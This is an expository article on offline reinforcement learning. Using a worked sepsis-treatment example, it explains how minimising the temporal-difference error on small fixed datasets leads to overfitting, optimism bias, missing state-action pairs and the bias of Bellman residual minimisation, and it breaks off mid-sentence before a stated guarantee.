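# Overfitting to the temporal-difference error on small offline datasets

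## Offline reinforcement learning and the temporal-difference error

Offline reinforcement learning trains an algorithm to make a series of decisions using a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. The record might hold the treatments that doctors gave to intensive-care patients, or the steering and braking of human drivers. The algorithm does not try out its own decisions during training. Typically, it fits a Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward to expect after a given action in a given situation. It fits this function by reducing the temporal-difference error (TD error), a measure of how much the Q-function's estimates for successive steps disagree.

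Minimizing the temporal-difference error is risky when the dataset is small. A Q-function can have a low error on every recorded step because it has fitted chance events in the data, such as two patients who happened to recover, and then give poor estimates for the next patient. Such overfitting occurs throughout machine learning, but here the algorithm is fitting partly to its own earlier estimates, which changes how overfitting behaves and makes it harder to detect.

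### States, actions and rewards

The treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, serves as a running example. Every four hours, a doctor reviews the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, then sets the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient's condition over the next four hours depends partly on that choice and partly on chance, and then the doctor chooses again.

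Reinforcement learning models a problem like this as a Markov decision process. The states are the conditions the patient can be in when the doctor chooses a treatment, the actions are the available treatments, and the rewards are numbers that score the results. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters in the patient's history. One recorded step is called a transition and written $(s, a, r, s')$, for the state, action, reward and next state.

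Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used real hospital records with 33 measurements that change over time and 5 that do not. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 actions, and the reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Because no single set of measurements captures a patient's whole condition, they trained a neural network to compress the history up to each point into one state. They tried time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The four-hour step is a convention that most studies took from a 2018 paper.

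Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With Sun and Tang's value of 0.99, a 100-point reward for survival twenty steps (80 hours) from now counts for about 82 points; with 0.9 it would count for about 12. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, a factor near 1 favours long-term results such as mortality, and a factor near 0 favours quick physiological improvement.

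A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing, which gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state. Its Q-function is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

$Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state, which is why much of the field concentrates on estimating it.

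A drastically simplified sepsis ward, with invented probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9, makes the arithmetic visible:

| State | Treatment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | Vasopressor | Normal pressure 80%, death 20% |
| Low pressure | Fluids only | Normal pressure 50%, still low 30%, death 20% |
| Normal pressure | Either | Discharge alive, reward 100 |

Every other reward is zero, and so is the value of anything after discharge or death.

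### The Bellman equation

The value of an action now equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the situations that might follow. That is the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy it reads

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right]$$

and for the best policy the average over next actions gives way to a maximum:

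$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

On the toy ward, normal pressure is worth 100 whatever the doctor does. A vasopressor at low pressure is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 72. The value of fluids alone depends on what the doctor will do if the pressure stays low. If the doctor always picks the better treatment from then on, fluids alone are worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 72), or about 64.4. If the doctor tosses a coin each time, fluids alone are worth about 63.3.

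When the transition probabilities are known, the Bellman equation can be solved by iteration. One starts from any Q-function, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new Q-function and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the sequence converges to the only function that satisfies the equation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from this method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that much later work builds on, before considering what to do when the probabilities are unknown.

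### Targets, bootstrapping and the TD error

Hospital records do not list probabilities. They show what happened to particular patients, one next state for each decision. For a single transition the right-hand side of the Bellman equation shrinks to a number that the algorithm can compute, the target, and the TD error is the difference between the target and the current estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \delta = y - Q(s,a)$$

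The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives two reasons why such a target is an estimate. The target uses one sampled next state instead of the Bellman equation's average over all possible next states, and it uses the current estimate of the next state's value instead of the true value. Building a target from one's own estimate is called bootstrapping.

The chapter's example is a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the commuter now expects another 35 minutes, 40 in all. A temporal-difference method immediately moves the first estimate towards 40. The main alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the commuter gets home and uses the actual time, 43 minutes. Bootstrapping learns sooner and from partial experience, but it relies on the forecast made at the car.

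Even a perfect Q-function can have a large TD error on every transition, because each transition samples only one possible outcome. In the toy ward, the correct value of a vasopressor at low pressure is 72. A patient who recovers yields a target of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and a TD error of +18, while a patient who dies yields a target of 0 and a TD error of −72. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors average to zero (0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 72 = 0), as a perfect Q-function's errors do at each state and action. A Q-function that brings the error on every recorded transition close to zero may have done so by fitting the chance outcomes of individual patients.

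### Fitted Q-iteration

In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) gave the name fitted Q-iteration to the procedure that turns this learning problem into a series of ordinary regressions. A regression fits a function to example inputs and their numerical outputs so that it can predict the output from the input. In fitted Q-iteration, the inputs are always the recorded state-action pairs, and only the outputs change from one regression to the next.

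The procedure starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere, so the targets in the first round are the recorded rewards, and the regression learns to predict the immediate reward. In each later round, the algorithm recomputes every target as the reward plus the discounted maximum of the Q-function it has just fitted, then runs a fresh regression. These targets are called frozen because they come from the previous Q-function and stay fixed while the regression fits the new one.

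Suppose the toy ward's record holds ten vasopressor decisions at low pressure (eight recoveries, two deaths) and ten fluids-only decisions (five recoveries, three patients still low, two deaths), plus some decisions at normal pressure. With so few distinct states, the regression amounts to averaging the targets for each state and treatment:

| Round | Normal pressure | Low, vasopressor | Low, fluids only |
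|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 72 | 45 |
| 3 | 100 | 72 | 64.4 |

Each round carries the value of survival back one more step. In round 2, the three patients whose pressure stayed low still have a target of zero, because round 1 assigned low pressure a value of zero. In round 3, their target is 0.9 × 72 = 64.8, and the estimate for fluids settles at the correct answer. In general, round $k$ approximates the best that a doctor could achieve with $k$ decisions left.

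The answers are exactly correct because the invented record matches the true percentages. With a recovery chance of 80%, exactly eight recoveries in ten occur only about 30% of the time. With nine recoveries, the same steps would have produced a value of 81, with no sign of an error.

Ernst and colleagues stress that the successive regressions are independent, so one can choose at each round how flexible the fitted function should be, given the sample size. In their ensembles of decision trees, completely random splits guaranteed that the sequence of Q-functions would converge, while less random splits gave consistently better results without the guarantee. They also show that stopping after $k$ rounds loses at most $2\gamma^k B/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards of up to 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, that bound falls below one point only after some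 1,440 rounds. It is a worst-case bound that assumes exact regressions, but it gives a sense of how many times an algorithm may reuse the same few records.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as Q-functions, mostly uses a looser version of fitted Q-iteration. As Levine and colleagues describe it, fitted Q-iteration runs each regression to completion, whereas the common deep methods take a limited number of gradient steps (small changes to the network that reduce the error) and compute the targets from a target network, an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes about every thousand steps.

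Fitted Q-iteration resembles ordinary regression, but however it is run, its targets are different. In *A Tutorial*, a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory, Che (2025) explains that supervised learning uses observed targets, whereas fitted Q-iteration uses estimated ones, whose errors can compound from step to step.

### What makes learning offline

Online reinforcement learning alternates between acting and learning. If an online algorithm wrongly concludes that a treatment is excellent, it will soon choose that treatment, see the poor result and correct itself. An offline algorithm cannot correct itself this way because it cannot try the treatment. Levine and colleagues define the offline setting as learning the best possible policy from a static dataset of transitions. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*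 (2026), "offline" became the dominant term after the tutorial by Levine and colleagues, who preferred it because "batch" has another meaning in machine learning.

The behaviour policy is the rule followed by whoever made the recorded decisions. In the sepsis data, it is the clinicians' habits. These were not recorded as probabilities, so Sun and Tang had to estimate them from what doctors did for similar patients. The behaviour policy matters because it determines which state-action pairs the dataset contains. To do better than the doctors, an algorithm must sometimes recommend something different, but value estimates for actions that the dataset rarely shows rest on extrapolation, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes.

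Medicine is one field that needs offline learning. Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let a partly trained policy treat patients, which leaves the histories of real patients as the only source of data. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where collecting enough data is hard, and warns that training on a small sample can lead to overfitting.

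It is also hard to know when to stop training without a way to test the policy. *NFQ2.0* (2025) revisits a neural-network form of fitted Q-iteration on a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the offline runs, the experimenters tested the current policy on the system after every four updates, only to monitor its progress. Two of three runs deteriorated within the first 400 updates, even though the experimenters had cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value to prevent this. They saw the decline because they could test on the cart, which a hospital with only its records could not do with a treatment policy.

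### Overfitting

In supervised learning, a model overfits when it fits quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. The standard test is to set aside some of the examples, fit the model on the rest, and track the error on both sets. The training error and the held-out (or validation) error both fall at first. If the model is flexible and the examples are few, the held-out error eventually levels off or rises while the training error keeps falling, because the model has started to overfit.

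*Sparse-Reg* (2025) demonstrates this overfitting with the kind of data used in offline reinforcement learning. The experimenters trained a network to copy the recorded actions, a supervised task, and validated it on separate data from the same behaviour policy. The training loss fell, but the validation error did not fall steadily with it. Restricting training to a sparse subset of the network's parameters gave the lowest validation error.

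When a network is trained to predict actions, held-out error is a clean test of overfitting because the correct answer for each example, the action actually taken, stays the same throughout training. The target for a held-out TD error can change during training because it contains the Q-function. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) proposes that this accounts for some of the overfitting in deep value learning: lowering the training error and then refreshing the target network can shift the targets on unseen transitions, so the validation error may rise with every update. A rising held-out TD error might therefore mean that the network has memorised its training data or that the targets have moved.

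Even a low held-out TD error does not guarantee the accurate values a doctor would need. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) restates the classical result that only the true value function solves the Bellman equation, so a Q-function whose TD errors average to zero at every state and action must be the right one. A small dataset cannot show that a Q-function meets this condition, because it contains only one next state for most of its state-action pairs and none for the pairs it lacks. This raises the questions of when a small TD error on the recorded transitions implies a small TD error in the domain they came from, and when that in turn implies accurate values.

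## The expected TD error and its average over a finite dataset

Training aims to produce a Q-function with small TD errors on future transitions, but an algorithm can compute TD errors only on recorded ones. Chen and colleagues define both kinds of error for a single round of fitted Q-iteration, in which the algorithm fits a new function $Q$ to fixed targets computed from the previous round's function, $Q^k$.

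### Two averages of the same squared error

The target for a transition is $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^k(s',a')$. Averaging it over next states, weighted by their true probabilities, gives the exact Bellman backup $\mathcal{B}Q^k(s,a)$, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $Q^k$ substituted in.

The expected TD error is the mean squared difference between $Q$ and the target over the whole domain $\mathcal{D}$:

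$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The empirical TD error is the mean of the same squares over the $N$ transitions in the dataset $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, whose targets are $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}}(Q) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\left(y_1 - Q(s_1,a_1)\right)^2 + \dots + \left(y_N - Q(s_N,a_N)\right)^2\right]$$

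The generalisation gap of a Q-function is its expected TD error minus its empirical TD error. A large positive gap means that the function fits the dataset much better than it fits the domain.

The expectation weights each state-action pair by $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$, its probability in the domain that produced the data. On a sepsis ward, that probability depends on which patients arrive and how the doctors treat them. A treatment that the doctors almost never choose therefore contributes almost nothing to the expected TD error, even if the Q-function's estimate for it is badly wrong. Chen and colleagues also treat the $N$ transitions as independent draws from the domain, which is a simplification because successive steps of one patient's stay are related.

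Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) had earlier drawn the same contrast with two algorithms in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. Exact-FQI computes the backup at every state-action pair from known transition probabilities and minimises the expected error. Sampled-FQI collects a limited number of transitions in each round and minimises the average error over them. Fu and colleagues could run both because they used eight small environments, including gridworlds and a discretised pendulum, that they could solve exactly. They describe overfitting as learning theory usually does, using the difference between the empirical and expected loss, which shrinks as the sample grows.

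### The best table of values under each average

The difference between the two objectives is easiest to see when the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Changing one entry affects only the squares that belong to that pair, so the minimisation splits into one small problem per pair. The derivative of the expected TD error with respect to a single entry is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(Q)}{\partial Q(s,a)} = 2P_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)\left(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}Q^k(s,a)\right)$$

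For any state-action pair with positive probability, this is zero only when the entry equals the exact Bellman backup. An algorithm that minimised the expected TD error in every round would therefore perform Q-value iteration with known transition probabilities, which converges to $Q^*$.

For the empirical TD error, let $N(s,a)$ be the number of recorded visits to the pair and $\bar{y}(s,a)$ the mean of the targets from those visits. The derivative becomes

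$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}_{\hat{\mathcal{D}}}(Q)}{\partial Q(s,a)} = \frac{2N(s,a)}{N}\left(Q(s,a) - \bar{y}(s,a)\right)$$

If the dataset contains at least one visit to $(s,a)$, the entry that minimizes the empirical TD error is the mean of the sampled targets. If it contains none, $N(s,a)$ and the derivative are both zero, so the empirical TD error is the same for every value of the entry. Chen and colleagues note that an algorithm with only the small dataset cannot compute an update for such a pair, so they also give some weight to a larger dataset from a related domain.

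An algorithm that minimises the empirical TD error replaces the exact average of the targets with a sample mean for state-action pairs in the dataset, and has no targets to average for other pairs. The error in the sample mean depends on how much the targets vary.

### Noise that no Q-function can remove

Because even a perfect Q-function has TD errors, the expected TD error usually has a floor above zero. To find the floor, write the difference between $Q$ and the target as the sum of two parts: the distance from $Q$ to the exact backup, and the distance from the exact backup to the sampled target. The second distance averages zero at each pair, so when one squares the sum and takes the expectation, the cross term vanishes:

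$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}Q^k(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The variance term is the noise in the targets. For a vasopressor at low pressure on the toy ward, the correct value is 72, and the TD error is +18 with probability 0.8 and −72 with probability 0.2. The mean squared TD error is therefore 0.8 × 324 + 0.2 × 5,184 = 1,296, and no other value gives a lower one.

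While the target is frozen, the variance of this noise depends on $Q^k$ and not on $Q$, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's expected TD error. The candidate with the lowest expected TD error is therefore still the one closest to the backup. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) derives the same split for problems with a fixed number of steps. In its version of fitted Q-iteration, each regression takes its targets from the function already fitted for the following step, so the variance is the same for all candidates in that regression. If each candidate also set its own target, the variance would differ between candidates and could change their ranking.

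The noise makes the size of the TD error hard to interpret. In the first round on the toy ward, every target is a recorded reward, and the table reaches an error of exactly zero. In the second round, the targets for a vasopressor are 90 or 0, and the lowest possible expected error for that pair rises to 1,296. The TD error has risen even though the Q-function has improved, since it has begun to reflect the value of survival. A TD error can be interpreted only by comparing it with the noise in its targets, and a small dataset gives a poor estimate of that noise.

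### Three visits and three hundred

With a finite sample, the noise does affect the fit, as an example with one action shows. Suppose a treatment given in a certain state leads one patient in ten to a next state worth 10 and everyone else to a next state worth 0, where a state's worth is its highest value under $Q^k$. There is no immediate reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is then 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.9 and its variance is 81 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.29. The best possible entry is the mean, 0.9, and its expected TD error is the variance, 7.29.

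Now suppose the record contains three visits. The fitted entry is the mean of three targets, and only four results are possible:

| Successes in three visits | Probability | Fitted entry | Empirical TD error | Expected TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 3 | 18 | 11.70 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 6 | 18 | 33.30 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9 | 0 | 72.90 |
| Average over datasets | | 0.9 | 4.86 | 9.72 |

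The fourth column gives the entry's average squared TD error on the same three targets used to compute it. The last column gives its expected squared TD error over the whole distribution of next states, which is 7.29 plus the squared distance between the entry and 0.9.

By far the most likely dataset contains three failures. The fitted entry is then 0, which matches all three targets, so the empirical TD error is zero. An algorithm with this dataset would rank the treatment below one that reliably yields 0.5, although the treatment is worth nearly twice as much.

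With one success in three visits, the empirical TD error is 18 and the expected TD error is 11.70, so the generalisation gap is negative. The average gap is 4.86, but a hospital has only one dataset, and its gap can be positive or negative. A large empirical TD error does not prove that the fit is bad, nor does an error of zero prove that it is good.

More visits bring the two errors together. With $n$ visits and a target variance of $\sigma^2$, the empirical TD error averages $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ and the expected TD error averages $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$:

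| Visits | Average empirical TD error | Average expected TD error | Average gap | Chance that every target is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 9.72 | 4.86 | 73% |
| 30 | 7.05 | 7.53 | 0.49 | 4% |
| 300 | 7.27 | 7.31 | 0.05 | about 2 in 100 trillion |

The fitted entry improves more slowly than the gap. Its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, the target variance divided by the visit count, so a hundred times as much data reduces its standard deviation only tenfold, from about 1.56 after three visits to 0.16 after 300. Chen and colleagues centre their analysis on $\sigma^2/n$, using its largest value among the recorded pairs to measure a small dataset's variability. They point out that the number of visits needed to hold this ratio constant grows in proportion to the target variance. In the example, reducing the standard deviation to 0.09, a tenth of the correct value, would take 900 visits.

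In the toy ward, ten patients per treatment are too few to reliably identify the better treatment. Even if the values of the next states are correct, the estimates from the ten vasopressor decisions and the ten fluids-only decisions each have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 16 points, while the true difference is less than 8.

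### Why the fitted function scores too well

The average gap of 4.86 after three visits consists of two equal halves. The fitted entry is the mean $m$ of the sampled targets, and the correct value is $\mu = 0.9$. The empirical TD error is lower at $m$ than at $\mu$ by exactly $(m-\mu)^2$, because the sample mean minimizes the mean squared error on the sample. The expected TD error is higher at $m$ than at $\mu$ by the same amount. Both differences grow as sampling noise moves the fitted entry further from $\mu$, and each averages $\sigma^2/n$, or 2.43.

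If a function is chosen before seeing the data, for example with an entry of 0.9 taken from a medical textbook, its empirical TD error still varies from one dataset to the next. But the average over datasets is 7.29, exactly its expected TD error, because the choice didn't depend on chance variation in the data. The empirical error can still be far off after three visits: it is 0.81 when all three patients fail to benefit. Its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the visit count, and is about 1.1 after 300 visits.

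On the dataset of three failures, an entry of 0 has an empirical TD error of 0 and the correct entry has 0.81, so the algorithm picks 0. The expected TD error in the domain reverses the ranking, with 8.10 for the entry of 0 and 7.29 for the correct entry. Each empirical score is an unbiased estimate of the expected error if one fixes the entry in advance. Bias enters when the algorithm keeps the entry with the lower score. With a table or a network, it chooses among infinitely many candidates, and the chosen one's low score is partly due to chance.

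Statisticians call this bias optimism. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces it to the reuse of the fitting data for evaluation. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, restate a theorem by the statistician Bradley Efron that gives its average size for any fitting procedure at all:

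$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\,\mathrm{df}, \qquad \mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}\left(y_i, \hat{f}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the target of the $i$-th example, $\hat{f}(x_i)$ is its fitted value, and df is the degrees of freedom. The covariance measures how strongly each fitted value depends on its own target. If the fitted value is the mean of three targets, raising one target by 3 raises it by 1. The three covariances then add up to $\sigma^2$, so the mean has one degree of freedom and the optimism is 2 × 7.29 / 3 = 4.86, as in the table.

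A table of values has one degree of freedom for each state-action pair in the dataset, because each visited entry is a separate mean. Its optimism grows with the number of visited pairs and shrinks with the number of transitions. Overfitting therefore depends on the number of transitions per visited pair, and a dataset of many thousands of transitions can still be small if they are spread over many thousands of pairs.

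Within one round of fitting, the average TD error on held-out transitions is an unbiased estimate of the expected TD error, because the function was fitted without them. This holds as long as the training and held-out transitions use the same frozen targets.

### Pairs that the record lacks

So far, every pair has appeared in the dataset at least once. If each independent draw has probability $p$ of producing a given pair, a dataset of $N$ transitions contains no copy of that pair with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-Np}$. Chen and colleagues use this bound in their guarantee, with $p$ set to the probability of the rarest pair.

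Suppose a very coarse model of a sepsis ward has ten patient states and 25 treatments, and that all 250 state-treatment pairs are equally likely. With 500 transitions, each pair appears twice on average but has a 13.5% chance of never appearing, so about 34 pairs are missing from the data. About 68 more appear exactly once. For those, the fitted entry equals the single recorded target, so the TD error is zero no matter how noisy the target is. The empirical TD error therefore can't be used to detect errors in the estimates for roughly 100 of the pairs. Seeing every pair at least once would take about 1,525 transitions on average.

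The expected number of missing pairs is lowest when all pairs are equally likely, but doctors choose some treatments more often than others. If half of the pairs account for 95% of the transitions, the expected number of missing pairs rises from 34 to about 105, nearly all of them in the less common half. That half has a total weight of only 5% in the expected TD error, but it matters a great deal to an algorithm that is looking for better treatments than the usual ones.

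Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, distinguish two causes of error. They call missing state-action pairs "absent data" and the distortion of transition probabilities by a finite number of visits "model bias". They also prove that repeatedly updating a Q-table from a fixed batch converges to the optimal Q-function of a different decision problem, in which each next state follows a state-action pair as often as it does in the batch. In this problem, any pair missing from the batch leads straight to a terminal state, with a final reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table.

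In the earlier example, the treatment that failed in all three visits truly is worthless in the substitute problem, and the algorithm has solved that problem correctly. An untried treatment keeps its initial value throughout training, so it is rated worthless if the table starts at zero and excellent if it starts at ten. The data support neither rating, and the choice of initial value for untried treatments doesn't change the empirical TD error.

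When every action has only one possible result, there is no noise, and a single visit to a pair gives its exact target. Missing pairs can still cause error, but Fujimoto and colleagues show that in such deterministic problems a policy that keeps to recorded pairs avoids it. A neural network has no separate entry for each pair, so training on recorded pairs also changes its output at unrecorded ones. The value of an untried treatment therefore depends on how much similar data there is and on how the network extrapolates.

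### All the errors in one table

One can now put the pieces together for the 250 pairs. Suppose that each of them has the same targets as the treatment above, 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and that an algorithm fits a table to 500 transitions. Averaged over possible datasets, the results are:

| Quantity | Average value |
|---|---|
| Expected TD error of the correct table | 7.29 |
| Empirical TD error of the fitted table | 4.14 |
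| Error of the fitted table on new next states at the recorded pairs | 10.44 |
| Expected TD error, with missing entries at 0 | 11.04 |
| Expected TD error, with missing entries at 10 | 22.09 |

The fitted table is much worse than the correct one, even though its average error on the record is lower, at 4.14 against 7.29. Its expected error is 10.44, and the gap between 4.14 and 10.44 arises because the table was chosen to fit the record. The record contains about 216 different pairs, so Efron's formula gives an optimism of 2 × 7.29 × 216 / 500, or about 6.3.

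The further step to 11.04 comes instead from weighting the pairs differently. The average over recorded pairs gives the most weight to the pairs with the most visits, which also have the most accurate entries. The average over the domain weights all 250 pairs equally, including those with one visit or none. Patil and colleagues distinguish error at the training inputs from error at newly drawn inputs, and Efron's theorem covers only the first.

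The missing pairs contribute only 0.11 to the 11.04, because the starting value of 0 happens to be close to the correct value, 0.9. With a starting value of 10, they contribute 11.16, more than the noise does. The record and the empirical TD error, 4.14, are the same in both cases.

The distinction between old and new inputs matters even more for neural networks. In real hospital records, most pairs are visited only once. A network flexible enough to fit every target exactly has as many degrees of freedom as there are transitions. In the example, its empirical TD error would be 0, and its error on new next states at the recorded pairs would be 14.58, twice the noise, no matter how many transitions were added. Yet Patil and colleagues stress that some such models predict well at new inputs, where their error can approach the noise level as the data grow. These models bend sharply towards each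 noisy target but stay smooth in between. An empirical TD error of zero therefore does not prove that the Q-function is bad, but the recorded transitions can no longer be used to tell whether it is.

### Frozen targets from the same transitions

All of these calculations hold $Q^k$ fixed and treat the sampled next states as fresh draws. The expected bound of Chen and colleagues also holds $Q^k$ fixed when averaging over next states. The formulas are exact if $Q^k$ is independent of the transitions that the algorithm is about to fit.

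Some procedures meet this condition by design. Sampled-FQI collects new transitions in every round. Duan and colleagues assume a separate sample for each step of the problem, so the function that supplies the targets comes from different transitions than those in the current regression. An offline algorithm with one small dataset usually has neither new transitions nor separate samples. From the second round on, its targets come from a function already fitted to the same patients, perhaps hundreds of times.

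On the toy ward, the targets of the three fluids-only patients whose pressure stayed low all use the same estimate for giving a vasopressor at low pressure. If a ninth recovery happened by chance and raised that estimate from 72 to 81, all three targets would be too high by 8.1 points. Freezing the targets keeps this error constant during the round, but averaging over three such patients, or three hundred, would not reduce it.

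## What finite-sample theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

While the targets are frozen, their noise is the same for every candidate Q-function, so the candidate with the lowest expected TD error is also the one closest to the exact Bellman backup. This approach requires a long series of regressions. Bellman residual minimisation avoids the series by computing each candidate's targets from the candidate itself and keeping the candidate with the smallest squared TD error, but it can fail even with unlimited data. Theorists have added assumptions to get around this failure, and their guarantees for small datasets depend on those assumptions.

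### Targets that move with the candidate

The Bellman error of a Q-function at a state-action pair is its TD error averaged over the possible next states, which equals $\mathcal{B}Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$. Duan and colleagues build their analysis on an identity that relates this quantity to the TD error $\delta$. If the state and action fix the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathcal{B}Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\left(\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right]$$

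When the targets are computed from $Q$ itself, the mean squared TD error still splits into the mean squared Bellman error and the variance of the targets given the state and action, as it does with frozen targets. But the variance now depends on $Q$, the function the algorithm is choosing. An algorithm can therefore lower the mean squared TD error either by reducing the Bellman error or by making the values of the next states more alike.

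Take again the treatment that leads one patient in ten to a state worth 10 and the others to a state worth 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the algorithm must now learn the values of those two states as well. Each pays its reward, 10 or 0, and the episode ends. Every patient contributes one transition for the treatment and one for the outcome, and there are infinitely many patients. Write $q$ for the value of the treatment, $x$ for the good outcome and $z$ for the bad one. The squared TD error per patient, added up over both transitions, averages

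$$0.1(q - 0.9x)^2 + 0.9(q - 0.9z)^2 + 0.1(x - 10)^2 + 0.9z^2$$

For any $x$ and $z$, the best $q$ is the mean target, $0.9(0.1x + 0.9z)$. Substituting it leaves

$$0.0729(x - z)^2 + 0.1(x - 10)^2 + 0.9z^2$$

The term in $(x - z)^2$ is the variance of the targets, and it shrinks as $x$ and $z$ move towards each other. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $x - z = 10/1.81$:

| | Correct values | Values with the lowest TD error |
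|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 10 | 5.97 |
| Bad outcome | 0 | 0.45 |
| Treatment | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Squared Bellman error per patient | 0 | 1.80 |
| Variance of the targets | 7.29 | 2.23 |
| Squared TD error per patient | 7.29 | 4.03 |

The algorithm's solution has a Bellman error of 1.80 because this removes about 5 points of variance. More patients would not help, because the table already describes an infinite number of them. Fitted Q-iteration reaches the correct values on the same record in two rounds.

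The algorithm's estimate for the treatment is still 0.9, so the damage is easy to miss. Suppose doctors occasionally give a second treatment that leads to the good state half the time, but they give it too rarely to change the fit. Its true value is 4.5, and the algorithm would estimate about 2.9. A third treatment with a guaranteed payoff of 4 would then look better than the second, although it is worse.

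In their theory survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) contrast this with ordinary regression, where the choice of predictor does not affect the noise in the labels.

### Two next states for one decision

In 1995 Leemon Baird proposed a remedy called double sampling, which draws two independent next states for each state and action. Duan and colleagues use the second next state to estimate the variance. They subtract half the squared difference between the values of the two next states from each squared TD error, which gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error.

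With the correct values in the example, two independent patients both end in the bad state 81% of the time and both in the good state 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases, their targets are 9 and 0, and half the squared difference is 40.5. The average correction is therefore 0.18 × 40.5 = 7.29, which equals the variance, so the correct values have an average corrected loss of zero. The shrunken values have a higher average corrected loss of 1.80.

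Double sampling requires repeating a decision from the same state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the usual way to do this, a simulator that returns a fresh next state each time someone queries it with the same state and action. Duan and colleagues also describe systems that an operator can return to the previous step. Hospital records allow neither, because they contain only the result of the treatment a patient received at a given moment.

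A record contains double samples if two patients happened to be in the same state and receive the same treatment. This happens constantly in the example, because there is only one starting state. When the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements, it almost never happens. Much of what follows depends on how often such pairs occur.

### Rademacher complexity

For data with double samples, Duan and colleagues prove a guarantee with almost no assumptions. Their setting has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1 and its own set of $n$ independent transitions, and there is no discounting. The algorithm chooses from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate Q-functions, with a set $\mathcal{F}_h$ for each step $h$. Write $\mathcal{E}(f)$ for the mean squared Bellman error of a candidate $f$ over the distribution that produced the data, averaged over the steps, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$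 for the smallest value that any candidate in the class reaches. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the candidate $\hat f$ with the lowest corrected loss then comes close to that minimum:

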